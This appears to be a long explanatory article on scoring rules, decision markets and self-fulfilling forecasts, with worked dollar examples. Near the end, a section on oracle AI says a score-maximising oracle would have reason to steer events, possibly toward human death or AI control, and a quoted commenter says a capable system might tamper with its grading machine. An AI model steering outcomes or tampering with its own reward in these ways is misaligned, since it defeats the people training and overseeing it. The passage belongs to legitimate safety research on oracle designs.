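No scoring rule can fix this completely if the company's decision rule is deterministic, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same action. The proof takes two lines:

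1. Take two reports that lead to the same action, agree about that action and differ only about another one.
2. Each report earns the same expected payment whichever of the two the forecaster believes, so honesty can't be strictly better under both beliefs.

(Such a pair always exists. With two actions and three possible forecasts for each, a rule without one could assign each action to at most three of the nine combinations, which leaves three combinations with no action.)

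A company may not mind errors about actions it doesn't take, as long as it picks the best one and gets an honest forecast for it. Othman and Sandholm show that a scoring rule can achieve this for a single expert, but the usual rules fail. An expert who is honest about the chosen action expects to be paid G(p), where p is that action's probability of success, so she wants the company to choose the action with the largest G(p). The quadratic and logarithmic rules treat success and failure alike, so she expects the same payment from an action with a 0.1 chance of success as from one with a 0.9 chance, and a larger payment from either than from one with an even chance.

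To match the company's interests, G must rise with the probability of success. The slope of G is the payment gap, so success must pay more than failure. Almost the same condition protects a company from sabotage. Chen and Kash show that the curve G(p) = p² produces Othman and Sandholm's rule, which is the charging version of the aligned quadratic rule. Under this rule, on the $1,000 scale, the consultant expects $250 from an autumn launch and $62.50 from a spring launch, so she recommends autumn.

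Chen and Kash also find matching rules for principals with other aims. One example is a principal who always picks the action whose probability of success is farthest from 0.5. The ordinary quadratic rule suits this principal because its curve can be written as 0.75 + (p − 0.5)². A company that uses this rule is therefore paying for advice on which action has the most predictable outcome.

### Decision markets

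Hanson proposed in 1999 that a principal could open one prediction market for each possible action, take the action with the best forecast and cancel all trades in the other markets. This is called a decision market. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how a decision market can go wrong.

A company will invest in either solar or wind energy. Market prices put the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind and cancels her solar trade, so she earns nothing. If she also pushes the wind price to zero, the company chooses solar and she expects to earn $111 on the $1,000 quadratic scale. She loses no money on her false wind forecast because the company cancels her wind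 trade.

A trader can also profit by exaggerating the chances of a worse action. Suppose the autumn launch is correctly priced at 0.8, and spring is priced at 0.4 but really has a 0.7 chance. An honest correction to 0.7 would earn nothing, because the company would still choose autumn. If the trader raises spring to 0.81, the company chooses spring. Compared with the old price, her forecast is closer to the truth, and she expects

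$1,000 × (0.3² − 0.11²) = $78.

The aligned quadratic rule doesn't help here, because its bonus cancels between one trader and the next. Othman and Sandholm prove that every scoring rule leaves some opportunity like this when the principal always picks the action with the highest forecast. Correcting a wrong price is profitable if the company takes that action, and overshooting the truth by a little barely reduces the profit. A trader can therefore gain whenever the worse action is badly underpriced but nearly as good as the best one.

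In a decision market, unlike an ordinary one, a trader can influence which old forecast the company compares with hers, because the comparison depends on which action the company takes. Later traders have little reason to correct a distorted forecast. If one of them moves the forecast for spring back from 0.81 to 0.7, the company chooses autumn again, which cancels that trader's own trade.

Chen and Kash point out that the problem disappears if traders trust the market to reach the right forecasts whatever they do themselves. Each trader expects the company to take the best action anyway, so an ordinary proper scoring rule is enough to keep her honest. But people who trade just before the close have good reason to doubt this. Chen and Kash also suggest occasionally paying a random trader for her own forecast alone, without subtracting the score of the previous one. The company's maximum loss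 then grows with the number of such payments.

### Taking every action with some probability

Forecasters will take every forecast seriously if the company might act on any of them, but choosing at random is not enough to keep them honest. Chen and Kash describe a company that picks each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, and pays by a rule that would keep a single expert honest. If the market prices are correct at 0.8 and 0.7, the next trader does best by moving both to 0.75. She gains only about $5 on the $1,000 scale, but the company can no longer tell which action is better.

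The company can solve this by giving every action some chance of being chosen, then dividing the score by the probability of the action it took. Chen and Kash found that this division is part of every strictly proper rule for a single expert. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the method to markets in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. If an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, forecasts about it are scored only one time in a hundred, but the score is multiplied by 100. On average, a forecaster therefore earns as much as if the company had tried every action and scored every forecast. The 2014 paper compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

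Suppose the company launches on the date with the higher forecast 99% of the time and on the other date 1% of the time. It uses the ordinary quadratic rule, and the consultant again believes that autumn has a 0.5 chance and spring a 0.25 chance. If she is honest, one of three things happens:

- The company launches in autumn and pays her about $758, whatever the result.
- It launches in spring, the launch fails and it pays her $93,750.
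- It launches in spring, the launch succeeds and it pays her $43,750.

Her average payment is $1,562.50, the sum of the $750 she would expect for a forecast of autumn alone and the $812.50 she would expect for spring. If she claims that autumn has only a 0.2 chance, the company launches in spring 99% of the time. Her average payment still falls by $90, the same amount she would lose by telling that lie in an ordinary forecast.

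The company pays for this honesty by sometimes choosing the worse date. The table assumes that a successful launch is worth $1 million.

| Chance of choosing the worse date | Average loss from choosing it | Payment if it is chosen and the launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25,000 | $9,375 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $93,750 |
| 0.1% | $250 | $937,500 |

The consultant's average payment is the same in every row, but the company's largest possible payment grows without limit as the company lowers the chance toward zero.

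*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* gives a formula for the smallest chance an action can have under a given budget. This minimum is the most the market could owe for the action before scaling, divided by the budget. If the spring market opened at 0.5 and closed at 0.25, it could owe at most $187.50. With a budget of $10,000, the company must therefore give a spring launch at least a 1.9% chance. It can choose this chance after seeing the final forecasts, since traders only need to know that every action has some chance.

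Traders can face large losses too. A trader who moved the spring price from 0.5 to 0.25 would owe $312.50 in an ordinary market if the launch succeeded. If the company had given spring a 1% chance of being chosen, she would owe $31,250, so the company would need large deposits from its traders. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same expected payments. In *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, Wang (2020) describes insurance that passes the market creator's risk to a third party. Neither method changes how often the company has to take a worse action.

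Scaling up the payments also makes sabotage more rewarding. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, an engineer who gives the spring launch a 0.1 chance of success is paid $800 more if it fails than if it succeeds. If the 1% draw selects spring, that difference becomes $80,000, and she has months to act on it. A company would have to also raise her outcome bonus from $1,000 to $100,000, or ask only people who can't affect the launch.

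The biggest practical obstacle is probably credibility, because forecasters know that once the forecasts are in, a manager has every reason to ignore the random draw and choose the better option. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who must be willing to hire the slower of two developers, and conclude that decision markets probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them in practice. A public draw would make cheating harder, but few patients would accept even a 1% chance of receiving the worse treatment to give forecasters a reason to be honest. Zero-sum scoring, which pays forecasters for outdoing each other, is one way to avoid random decisions. In January 2026 Brown and McCormick still described using markets to make real decisions as a hard problem in general.

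### Paying for a recommendation

A company that wants to take the best action every time can ask one expert to recommend it. The simplest payment is a share of the profits, which gives the expert the same interest as the company. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what else the company can learn by paying for a forecast along with the recommendation. They call the formulas for this payment "decision scoring rules".

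They find that such a rule can strictly reward the expert only for recommending the best action and honestly forecasting its expected utility. A bonus for predicting any other detail correctly would tempt the expert to recommend an action whose details are easier to predict.

The project is worth 10 to the company if it finishes on time, 4 if it is late and 0 if it is cancelled. A cautious plan is certain to finish late. A risky plan has equal chances of finishing on time and being cancelled, so its average utility is 5. The company uses the earlier formula, which pays 50 + m × utility − m²/2 dollars for a reported average of m. An honest expert expects $58 if she recommends the cautious plan and $62.50 if she recommends the risky one, so she recommends the risky one.

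Now suppose the company also wants to know the probability of cancellation, so it adds a quadratic score for all three outcomes, worth up to $10. The cautious plan earns the full $10 because its outcome is certain, while the risky plan earns $5 on average. The totals are $68 for the cautious plan and $67.50 for the risky one, so the expert recommends the cautious plan, although it is worse. A smaller score would solve the problem for these two plans, but not for plans closer in value. The limit resembles the one for forecasters who can act, because choosing a plan changes the probabilities just as an act would.

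The company can still reward forecasts of things that the recommendation doesn't affect. For instance, if it is waiting for a regulator's answer before it chooses a plan, it can ask the expert to recommend a plan for each possible answer, and pay her separately for predicting the answer. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules include this kind of evidence, which the principal sees before acting.

Chen and colleagues (2014) found that a payment rule for recommendations exists only if some convex function ranks the possible results in the principal's order of preference. Such a function always exists for a principal who maximises expected value, but not for one who would rather choose at random. Suppose a hospital has one dose for two equally sick patients, and its manager thinks drawing lots is fairer than choosing either patient. No such payment rule will reliably get an expert to recommend the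 draw, because she can always expect to be paid at least as much for recommending one of the two patients.

### Recommendations from several experts

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that much the same limits apply to several experts if the others' information never rules out anything that one expert might know. A company therefore has to stop experts from betting against the project, and it also can't pay them according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. If two pieces of evidence imply the same expected utility and the same predictions about what the other experts know, the company must pay the same for both, even if one completely changes its view of the alternatives and the other changes nothing, so an expert whose information turns out to be worthless may still earn money.

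They suggest setting the size of each expert's reward in advance, based on how much the company would pay to learn what she knows. That gives experts a reason to collect useful information, but the company has to judge that information's value before seeing it.

The rules can be looser when experts have different kinds of knowledge. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the first expert sometimes knows the best action and the second knows only how likely each outcome is. When the first expert recommends an action, the company always follows it. The second expert then can't steer the decision, so the company can pay them an ordinary quadratic score for predicting the result. A company could apply this more widely by separating the people who advise on a choice from those who forecast its consequences.

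### Forecasters who care about the decision

So far, the consultant has cared only about her fee. Boutilier studies experts who also gain or lose from what the principal decides. He assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event they forecast, so the principal can always check the forecast.

Suppose a company asks a division head whether fuel prices will rise next year. If she gives a probability of at least 0.6, the company will fund her electric van project, which is worth $200 to her whatever happens to fuel prices. The company pays her by the quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale. If she believes the probability is 0.5, reporting 0.6 costs her $10 in expected score but gains her $200. She will exaggerate whenever she believes the probability is between about 0.15 and 0.6.

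Boutilier's solution is a compensation rule, which subtracts from the expert's payment whatever she gains from the principal's decision. If the company funds the project, it pays the division head $200 less. Her payment and her benefit from the project then add up to an ordinary quadratic score, so she does best to report honestly. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form, though any convex curve can replace the quadratic one.

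The company doesn't need to reveal that the threshold is 0.6. It can promise to deduct the value of whatever decision it makes, as long as she can check the decision afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without making the deduction is less effective. She would find it harder to tell when a lie would help her, but she would still exaggerate if she thought the threshold was probably just above her belief.

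Getting an expert with a large stake to take part is expensive. If the project is worth $2,000 to the division head, the company has to deduct $2,000 when it funds the project, so she would owe at least $1,000. She might prefer to say nothing and hope the company funds it anyway. To ensure she takes part, whatever she thinks the company would do without her forecast, it must add $1,250 to every payment. Her score and her benefit from the project then average at least $2,000 in total, the most she could get from the project alone. But the company now pays her an average of at least $2,000 when it turns the project down. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose stakes are small, whose interests match the principal's, or who have to give a forecast as part of their job.

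### When the company can only guess the stake

A company will rarely know exactly how much a project is worth to the person promoting it. Suppose it thinks the division head would gain between $150 and $250, so it deducts $200 if it funds the project. If her true gain is $250, funding brings her $50 after the deduction. She will exaggerate when her belief p is between about 0.38 and 0.6, because the $50 is then more than the penalty of $1,000 × (0.6 − p)². If her gain is $150, she loses $50 when the company funds the project, so she will report just under 0.6 when her belief is between 0.6 and about 0.82.

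Boutilier proves that an expert can gain only a limited amount by lying if the principal roughly knows her stake. If the principal knows each of her possible benefits to within some amount, she can gain at most twice that amount, or at most that amount if the principal consistently uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint. A small gain can still lead to a large lie, because the quadratic rule barely penalizes small errors. Suppose funding the project costs the company $1,000 for every percentage point by which the true probability falls short of 0.6. The division head's remaining $50 could then cost the company up to $22,400.

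Raising the scale helps slowly. Quadrupling the payment halves the largest profitable lie and reduces the company's maximum loss to about $11,200. As a cheaper approach, Boutilier suggests making the curve G bend most sharply near the threshold, because a lie that doesn't change the decision does no harm.

The extreme case of this is the earlier choice between a fixed sum and a contract. If the division head takes a certain $600, the company won't fund the project. If she takes a contract that pays $1,000 if fuel prices rise, the company will fund the project and deduct $200. The deduction leaves her with $50 of her gain, so she chooses wrongly only if she believes the probability of a rise is between 0.55 and 0.6. The company then loses at most $5,000.

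Compensation is harder to use in a market, because each trader may reverse a decision that the previous one helped bring about. Boutilier considers having each trader pay the previous one the total of her score and her benefit from the decision. But a trader with a small stake may then have to pay more than she can expect to receive, so the principal may have to subsidise her.

### A vaccine supplier in a flu market

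A market can sometimes get accurate information from a trader with a known stake in the forecast, even without compensating her. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues imagine that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a market forecast of the flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy. A supplier trades first and earns more from vaccine sales if the final forecast is high. A second trader then combines the supplier's forecast with their own information.

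Suppose the supplier has either strong evidence, which implies a 0.7 chance of a severe season, or weak evidence, which implies a 0.3 chance. The market uses the logarithmic rule with b set to $100. If the second trader believes the evidence is strong, the supplier expects an extra $58 in sales. Reporting 0.7 on weak evidence costs the supplier only $34 in expected trading losses, so the second trader can't assume that a report of 0.7 reflects strong evidence.

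A supplier with strong evidence can prove it by reporting a higher probability than it believes. Reporting 0.8 would cost a supplier with weak evidence about $58, as much as it could gain from the lie, but would cost one with strong evidence only about $3. A supplier with strong evidence therefore reports 0.8, and one with weak evidence honestly reports 0.3. The second trader can then tell them apart and moves the price to the correct forecast, earning the money that the supplier gave up.

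As the stake grows, the supplier has to accept a larger expected loss to be believed. If the second trader's trust is worth $500 to the supplier, the supplier has to push the price above 0.999 and expects to lose about $179. Chen and colleagues show that this kind of signalling is possible only if a supplier with strong evidence is willing to exaggerate at least as far as one with weak evidence. That is always true if the two traders' information is independent. Even then, the market doesn't recover all the information in some other equilibria.

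The signal also fails if the second trader isn't sure whether the first has a stake. An independent forecaster with strong evidence would report 0.7. A supplier with weak evidence can pose as that forecaster for $34, so the second trader has to discount even honest reports of 0.7. Chen and colleagues prove that some information is always lost in this case if the outside stake is large enough. An agency that lets vaccine suppliers trade should therefore tell the other traders who the suppliers are.

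## When publishing the forecast changes the event

Even if the principal does nothing, the public may react to a forecast in a way that changes the event, as when a published forecast starts a bank run. A candidate's supporters may stay at home because forecasters expect her to win. A newspaper that pays for such forecasts may want only an accurate number, but publishing it affects whether the event happens.

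Let f(r) be the probability of the event after the newspaper publishes a forecast of r. The forecast is self-confirming if f(r) = r, meaning that it is correct once everyone has reacted to it. Papers on the subject call this a fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a bank run is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-confirming. A forecast of 0.3 is not, because it reassures depositors, which lowers the probability to about 0.25.

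An event with two outcomes always has at least one self-confirming forecast if its probability responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. It has exactly one if each extra point in the forecast moves the probability by clearly less than a point. If the probability does jump, there may be no self-confirming forecast. Boeken and colleagues describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Distancing prevents the outbreak, which otherwise happens, so any published probability would be wrong. Separate forecasts for each policy would avoid this, but they bring back the problems of forecasts conditional on actions.

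### Why an honest forecaster exaggerates

Suppose a candidate's chance of winning an election is f(r) = 0.525 + 0.25r, so each extra point in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the candidate's chance. The only self-confirming forecast is 0.7. Under the quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale, a forecaster who reports 0.7 expects $790. If she reports 0.8, the candidate's chance rises only to 0.725, so she knows her forecast is wrong, but she expects $795, the most she can expect from any report.

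Her expected payment is

1 − f(r)(1 − f(r)) − (r − f(r))².

The last term is the usual penalty for misreporting, and the rest is what an honest forecaster would earn at the final probability. A forecaster who reports 0.8 instead of 0.7 gains about $10.60 by making the result more predictable and loses about $5.60 for inaccuracy.

She starts to exaggerate because, after a report of 0.7, she would already be paid $400 more if the candidate won than if the candidate lost. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post by members of the same research team, compares her to a trader who buys extra shares at a loss to raise the value of the shares she already owns. The first small exaggeration costs her almost nothing because the penalty is the square of the error. If the self-confirming forecast were 0.3, she would be paid more if the candidate lost, so she would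 understate the candidate's chances.

The table keeps the self-confirming forecast at 0.7 and varies how much each extra point in the forecast adds to the candidate's chance.

| Effect of each extra point | Best report, quadratic rule | Resulting probability | Best report, logarithmic rule | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
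| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster reports that the candidate is certain to win once the effect reaches 0.375. The logarithmic rule prevents this, because she would owe an infinite amount if the candidate lost.

The incentive is more alarming in the bank example, where the forecaster maximises her expected payment by starting a run. The quadratic rule pays an average of $910 for either self-confirming forecast, 0.1 or 0.9, so she gains nothing by choosing the one that keeps the bank open. If she instead reports that a run is certain, its probability becomes 0.946 and she expects $946. The most she can expect from a low forecast is about $922.

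The aligned quadratic rule, with "no run" as the good outcome, reverses this choice. She then does best by reporting a 2% chance of a run, which makes the true chance about 8%. The bank probably survives, but readers get a forecast that is too reassuring.

### Every strictly proper rule has this problem

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule always makes a self-confirming forecast the best report, even when only one such forecast exists.

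1. Imagine a public so trusting that f(r) = r for every forecast. All forecasts are then self-confirming, and the forecaster expects G(r). Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast pays more than p.
2. Now make the public slightly less trusting, so that the probability moves a little way from each forecast towards p. Only p is still self-confirming.
3. If the change is small enough, the expected payment for the other forecast barely falls, so it still beats p.

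The public in this proof is extremely easy to influence, but the problem also arises when the public is less responsive. If f is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth responses, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 will be both self-confirming and the best report. Such a forecast can be both only if the payment gap there is exactly zero or a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event.

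If each extra point in the forecast moves the probability by at most L points, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most L times the largest value of |G′/G″|, the slope of the curve divided by how sharply it bends. This limit is L/2 for the quadratic rule and about 0.22L for the logarithmic rule. If L is below 1, the best report's distance from the self-confirming forecast is at most the same limit divided by 1 − L. In the election example, the quadratic rule's limits are 0.125 for the distance from the resulting probability and 0.167 for the distance from the self-confirming forecast. The actual distances are 0.075 and 0.1.

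### Shrinking the error

With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with the rate at which the slope changes. The curve G(r) = e^(Kr)/K has a slope of e^(Kr), which changes at a rate of K·e^(Kr). The slope divided by its rate of change is therefore 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. If L is 0.25, setting K to 25 keeps the error to at most 0.01.

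This curve never slopes down, so the rule is also principal-aligned if r is the probability of the good outcome. But its stakes are very uneven. With K at 25, a small misreport that costs the forecaster one cent when the probability is 0.25 costs her about $2,700 when the probability is 0.75. She therefore has the least reason to be careful when the good outcome is unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a tight guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They add that an AI model trained this way might forecast much worse in the range where the stakes are low.

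With three outcomes, even an impractical rule can't make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a little influence, the worst-case error under any proper rule is at least roughly proportional to that influence. This limit comes from the shape of G, which can be pictured as a landscape over a triangle of possible forecasts. For the same method to work, every contour line would have to curve very tightly, but lines that curve so tightly can't cross the triangle.

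Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a linear response, the theoretical limit was exact for some events when L was at most 0.5. For example, if L is 0.5 and the self-confirming forecast is just above 0.5, the best report is 1 and the true probability is about 0.75. At higher values of L, the largest error shrinks because the public makes almost any forecast come true.

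For five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear responses and dropped 52 because the calculation took more than two minutes. The average error was 0.10, roughly what a forecaster would get by overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. Half the errors were below 0.076. The distance between the self-confirming forecast and one that gives all outcomes equal probability predicted the error better than the strength of the forecast's influence did. These responses were invented, so the averages are only a rough guide to real elections or banks.

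### Paying for accuracy alone

The forecaster exaggerates because an ordinary score also rewards predictability. Boeken and colleagues remove that part of the score when the principal can observe several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose a road agency publishes a 0.8 chance of a traffic jam on each of n similar days, and jams occur on a share s of them. It charges the forecaster in proportion to

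(s − 0.8)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, so the average charge equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. This average is zero for any self-confirming forecast and positive for all others. The method needs at least two observed outcomes, so it cannot be used for an election, which happens only once.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts that can influence the outcome. Even with audits, strictly proper scoring rules fail to deter manipulation in this model, but a simple class of other rules deters it.

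### A market of many small traders

A large group of forecasters can reduce the error without an unusual scoring rule. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, traders submit forecasts at the same time and a proper rule scores each one. The published price is an average of the forecasts that gives more weight to traders with more capital. Each trader bears the whole penalty for her own error but has little influence on the event, so the limit on her error is multiplied by her weight.

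In the election example, 100 equally weighted traders would each report about 0.7007, compared with 0.8 for a single forecaster. If one trader had most of the capital, the small traders would still forecast the result accurately, but the large trader could push the published price away from it. The small traders' forecasts would then be a better guide than the published price.

The model assumes that all traders know how the public will respond and that each trades once. It doesn't determine which self-confirming forecast the market will reach. In the bank example, traders could all report 0.1 or all report 0.9, and either price would be accurate.

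### Forecasts by AI systems

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote their paper with oracle AI in mind. An oracle is a proposed AI system that answers questions but takes no other action, which may make it safer than one that pursues goals in the world. A proper scoring rule seems a natural objective for training an oracle, and developers already train language models with the logarithmic rule. But an oracle that maximises its score would have a reason to steer events through its answers. According to the earlier post, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which humans are dead or under an AI's control.

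The paper instead changes what the training rewards. At each step, the training procedure holds the outcome's probability fixed and adjusts the forecast to match it. The probability then responds to the new forecast, and the procedure repeats. In the election example, a first forecast of 0.2 gives a probability of 0.575. Forecasting 0.575 gives 0.669, forecasting 0.669 gives 0.692, and the sequence settles at 0.7. Exaggerating would raise the system's score, but the system never learns to do it because no step gives it credit for moving the probability.

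In the bank example, this procedure ends at 0.1 if it starts at 0.5, but at 0.9 if it starts at 0.7. The system is honest in both cases and doesn't choose a run to improve its score, but a run may still happen. Oesterheld and colleagues think such systems would probably be safer than score-maximisers, especially if people used them only where there was a single self-confirming forecast and it was harmless.

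It is also uncertain whether a trained system would ignore its own influence. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical training data contain no cases in which the system's own forecast affected the outcome. A system that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could fit such data equally well.

### Paying only when the forecast stayed hidden

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding a forecast only if nobody saw it before the event. They call an AI system trained this way a counterfactual oracle. A newspaper could pay a human forecaster in the same way:

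1. The forecaster submits a sealed forecast to an automated system.
2. The system makes a random draw, which hides the forecast with a probability of 5%.
3. If the forecast is hidden, nobody reads it until the event is over. The system then scores it and pays 20 times the usual amount.
4. Otherwise, the newspaper publishes the forecast and pays nothing for its accuracy.

Suppose the candidate has a 0.6 chance of winning if no forecast appears. If the forecaster reports 0.6 and the draw hides it, she receives $16,800 for a win and $12,800 for a defeat, an average of $15,200. Because she is paid only 5% of the time, her expected payment is $760, the same as under the ordinary quadratic rule for an event she couldn't influence. Reporting 0.8 would lower her expected payment by $40, and she couldn't recover any of it by influencing voters, because they never see a forecast that she is paid for.

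As with the scaled-up payments in decision markets, her average reward for research stays the same but her income becomes much riskier. The newspaper also has to go without a forecast one time in 20. That is usually a smaller loss than the deliberately bad decisions that give forecasters in those markets a reason to report honestly.

### A forecast of a different world

The hidden forecast describes what would happen if nobody saw it, but the newspaper publishes it 95% of the time. When voters read 0.6, the candidate's chance rises to 0.675, so the published forecast is wrong by 0.075, the same error as under the ordinary quadratic rule. The forecaster no longer has a reason to influence the result, but readers don't get a more accurate forecast.

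Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden, a company earned its baseline profit. If investors and customers saw it, the company earned 70% of the baseline plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was hidden, and its error on those cases fell to zero. It forecast a profit of 6 for a company with a baseline of 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have been accurate only if it had been 10.5.

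A newspaper could estimate f by comparing the outcomes of many hidden and published forecasts, then use f to correct the number it prints. For a bank regulator, the uncorrected forecast may be more useful, since it gives the risk of a run before any forecast has alarmed depositors. But if that risk is high, publishing it could make a run more likely.

The method also requires that the principal can check the outcome in cases where the forecast stays hidden. For example, if a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to try the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast.

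### Other forecasters and other acts

Hiding one forecast achieves little if people read another one instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that when the draw hides an oracle's forecast, the principal must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would expect this and forecast a world that reacts to the second oracle's answer.

Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies that each run a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own forecast but assumes people will read the other's. In the election example, two such forecasters would each report f of the other's number, and the only consistent pair of reports is 0.7 and 0.7, which happens to be accurate. In the bank example, both could equally well report 0.9. Hiding all the forecasts together on a single draw would avoid this, but rival companies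 would have to agree to share the draw.

An AI system also learns more slowly under this method, because it learns only from the hidden cases. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post, explains that in machine learning the draw must come after the system has answered, so that the system can't behave differently in the hidden cases. A commenter there objected that a physical machine still does the grading, so a capable system might look for ways to tamper with that machine.

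Human forecasters can also affect the event by means other than their forecasts, and the larger payments make sabotage more rewarding, as they do in a decision market. Suppose a company hides some forecasts of its product launch because published forecasts affect customer orders. An engineer who has forecast a failure and sees that her forecast hasn't appeared knows she will be paid on the larger scale. The company could remove her incentive to cause the failure with an outcome bonus of $20,000, payable only when the forecast was hidden. On average, this would cost the same as the usual $1,000 bonus.

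## Scoring forecasters against each other

A company that suspects its consultant of steering the launch date can hire a second consultant and pay each of them only for beating the other. Hudson proved that this competition can let a principal take the best action every time, which Othman and Sandholm had shown to be impossible with one expert and a rule that treats all outcomes alike. It works as follows:

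1. Each forecaster predicts the result of every possible action.
2. The company chooses an action from the forecasts.
3. Once the result is known, the company scores each forecast for that action by an ordinary strictly proper rule, such as the quadratic rule.
4. It pays each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others.

The scoring is called zero-sum because the payments add up to zero. Forecasters who are equally good expect to earn nothing from it, so the company will usually have to pay them a fee as well. A fee fixed in advance doesn't affect their reports.

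### Why steering no longer pays

Suppose again that the launch has a 0.5 chance of success in autumn and a 0.25 chance in spring, and that two consultants, Nora and Tom, both know this. If Nora worked alone under the quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale, persuading the company to launch in spring would raise her expected payment by $62.50. With Tom as a rival, the company pays her the difference between her score and his. Switching to spring raises both expected scores by $62.50, so if both forecast honestly for the chosen date, she expects zero whichever date the company chooses.

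Lying also costs her money. For each date in the table, the company counts only the higher of the two forecasts, then picks the date where that forecast is higher. Hudson calls this an optimistic decision rule in a preprint.

| What they report | Launch date | Nora expects | Tom expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Autumn | $0 | $0 |
| Nora gives autumn 0.2, Tom is honest | Autumn | −$90 | $90 |
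| Nora gives spring 0.6, Tom is honest | Spring | −$122.50 | $122.50 |
| Both give autumn 0.2 | Spring | $0 | $0 |

The lie in the last row succeeds, but the consultants won't keep it up if each cares only about the payment. Either can report 0.5 for autumn instead. The company then launches in autumn, and the honest consultant wins $90 from the other.

Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who gives a single number scores best by reporting exactly 70%, so the patients get no extra care and most of them die. Asking her for separate forecasts with and without extra care doesn't help, because she then scores best by truthfully reporting 90% without it and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it. On the $1,000 quadratic scale,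 she gains $70 by lying. If an honest rival reported the 20% risk with extra care, the hospital would provide it and the liar would expect to lose more than $490.

### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem assumes two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities for every action, care only about their average payment, and can affect the result only through the principal's choice. It also assumes that the principal follows the optimistic rule and ranks the possible forecasts consistently. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no forecaster can do better by changing only her own. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the forecasters are honest about that action.

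The proof has three steps:

1. Anyone can make sure of an expected payment of at least zero by being honest about everything, since nobody can expect a higher score than an honest forecaster. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly zero.
2. Suppose someone makes a worse action look so good that the principal takes it. Another forecaster could report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and would then expect more than zero. This contradicts the first step.
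3. Suppose someone makes the best action look worse than it is. Another forecaster could report the truth about it, which would lead the principal to take it, and would again expect more than zero.

The guarantee is weaker for actions the principal doesn't take. Complete honesty is always an equilibrium, and nobody gains by lying about an untaken action, but small lies cost nothing. Large lies can lose the liar money. Suppose the spring launch has a 0.4 chance and Tom reports 0.1. Nora can report 0.51, which makes the company choose spring. Her error costs her about $12 and Tom's costs him $90, so she expects to win $78. To be safe from this, Tom must report at least 0.3. But if spring's true chance is 0.25, even a report of zero is safe under the quadratic rule, because Nora would have to exaggerate by as much as Tom understates. Under the logarithmic rule, he would still have to report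 at least 0.08. Forecasts are therefore most reliable for actions that are nearly as good as the best one.

Hudson also gives a rule that strictly rewards honesty about every action. The principal takes an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. The rule is too fragile to use, because if Nora and Tom agreed about autumn but differed by a hundredth about spring, the company would have to launch in spring.

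A manager may also dislike the optimistic rule, since it ignores the more worried forecaster. With two forecasters, the company can use the average of their forecasts instead, if it maximises expected utility. With more than two, averaging can leave a mistake uncorrected. Suppose ten consultants all report 0.1 for autumn and 0.25 for spring. If one instead reports 1 for autumn and 0 for spring, the averages become 0.19 and 0.225, so the company still chooses spring. Since no consultant can change the decision alone, nobody has a reason to correct the forecast for autumn. The Hudson preprint shows that the problem disappears if forecasters can form groups. If nine of the ten switched to 0.5 for autumn, the company would choose autumn and each of the nine would win about $18 from the tenth.

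Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and follow her forecasts. An honest consultant among the ten would then have a one-in-ten chance of getting an autumn launch and winning $160. In equilibrium the company still always takes the best action, because all the forecasters lead it to the same choice.

### Long lists of actions and random choices

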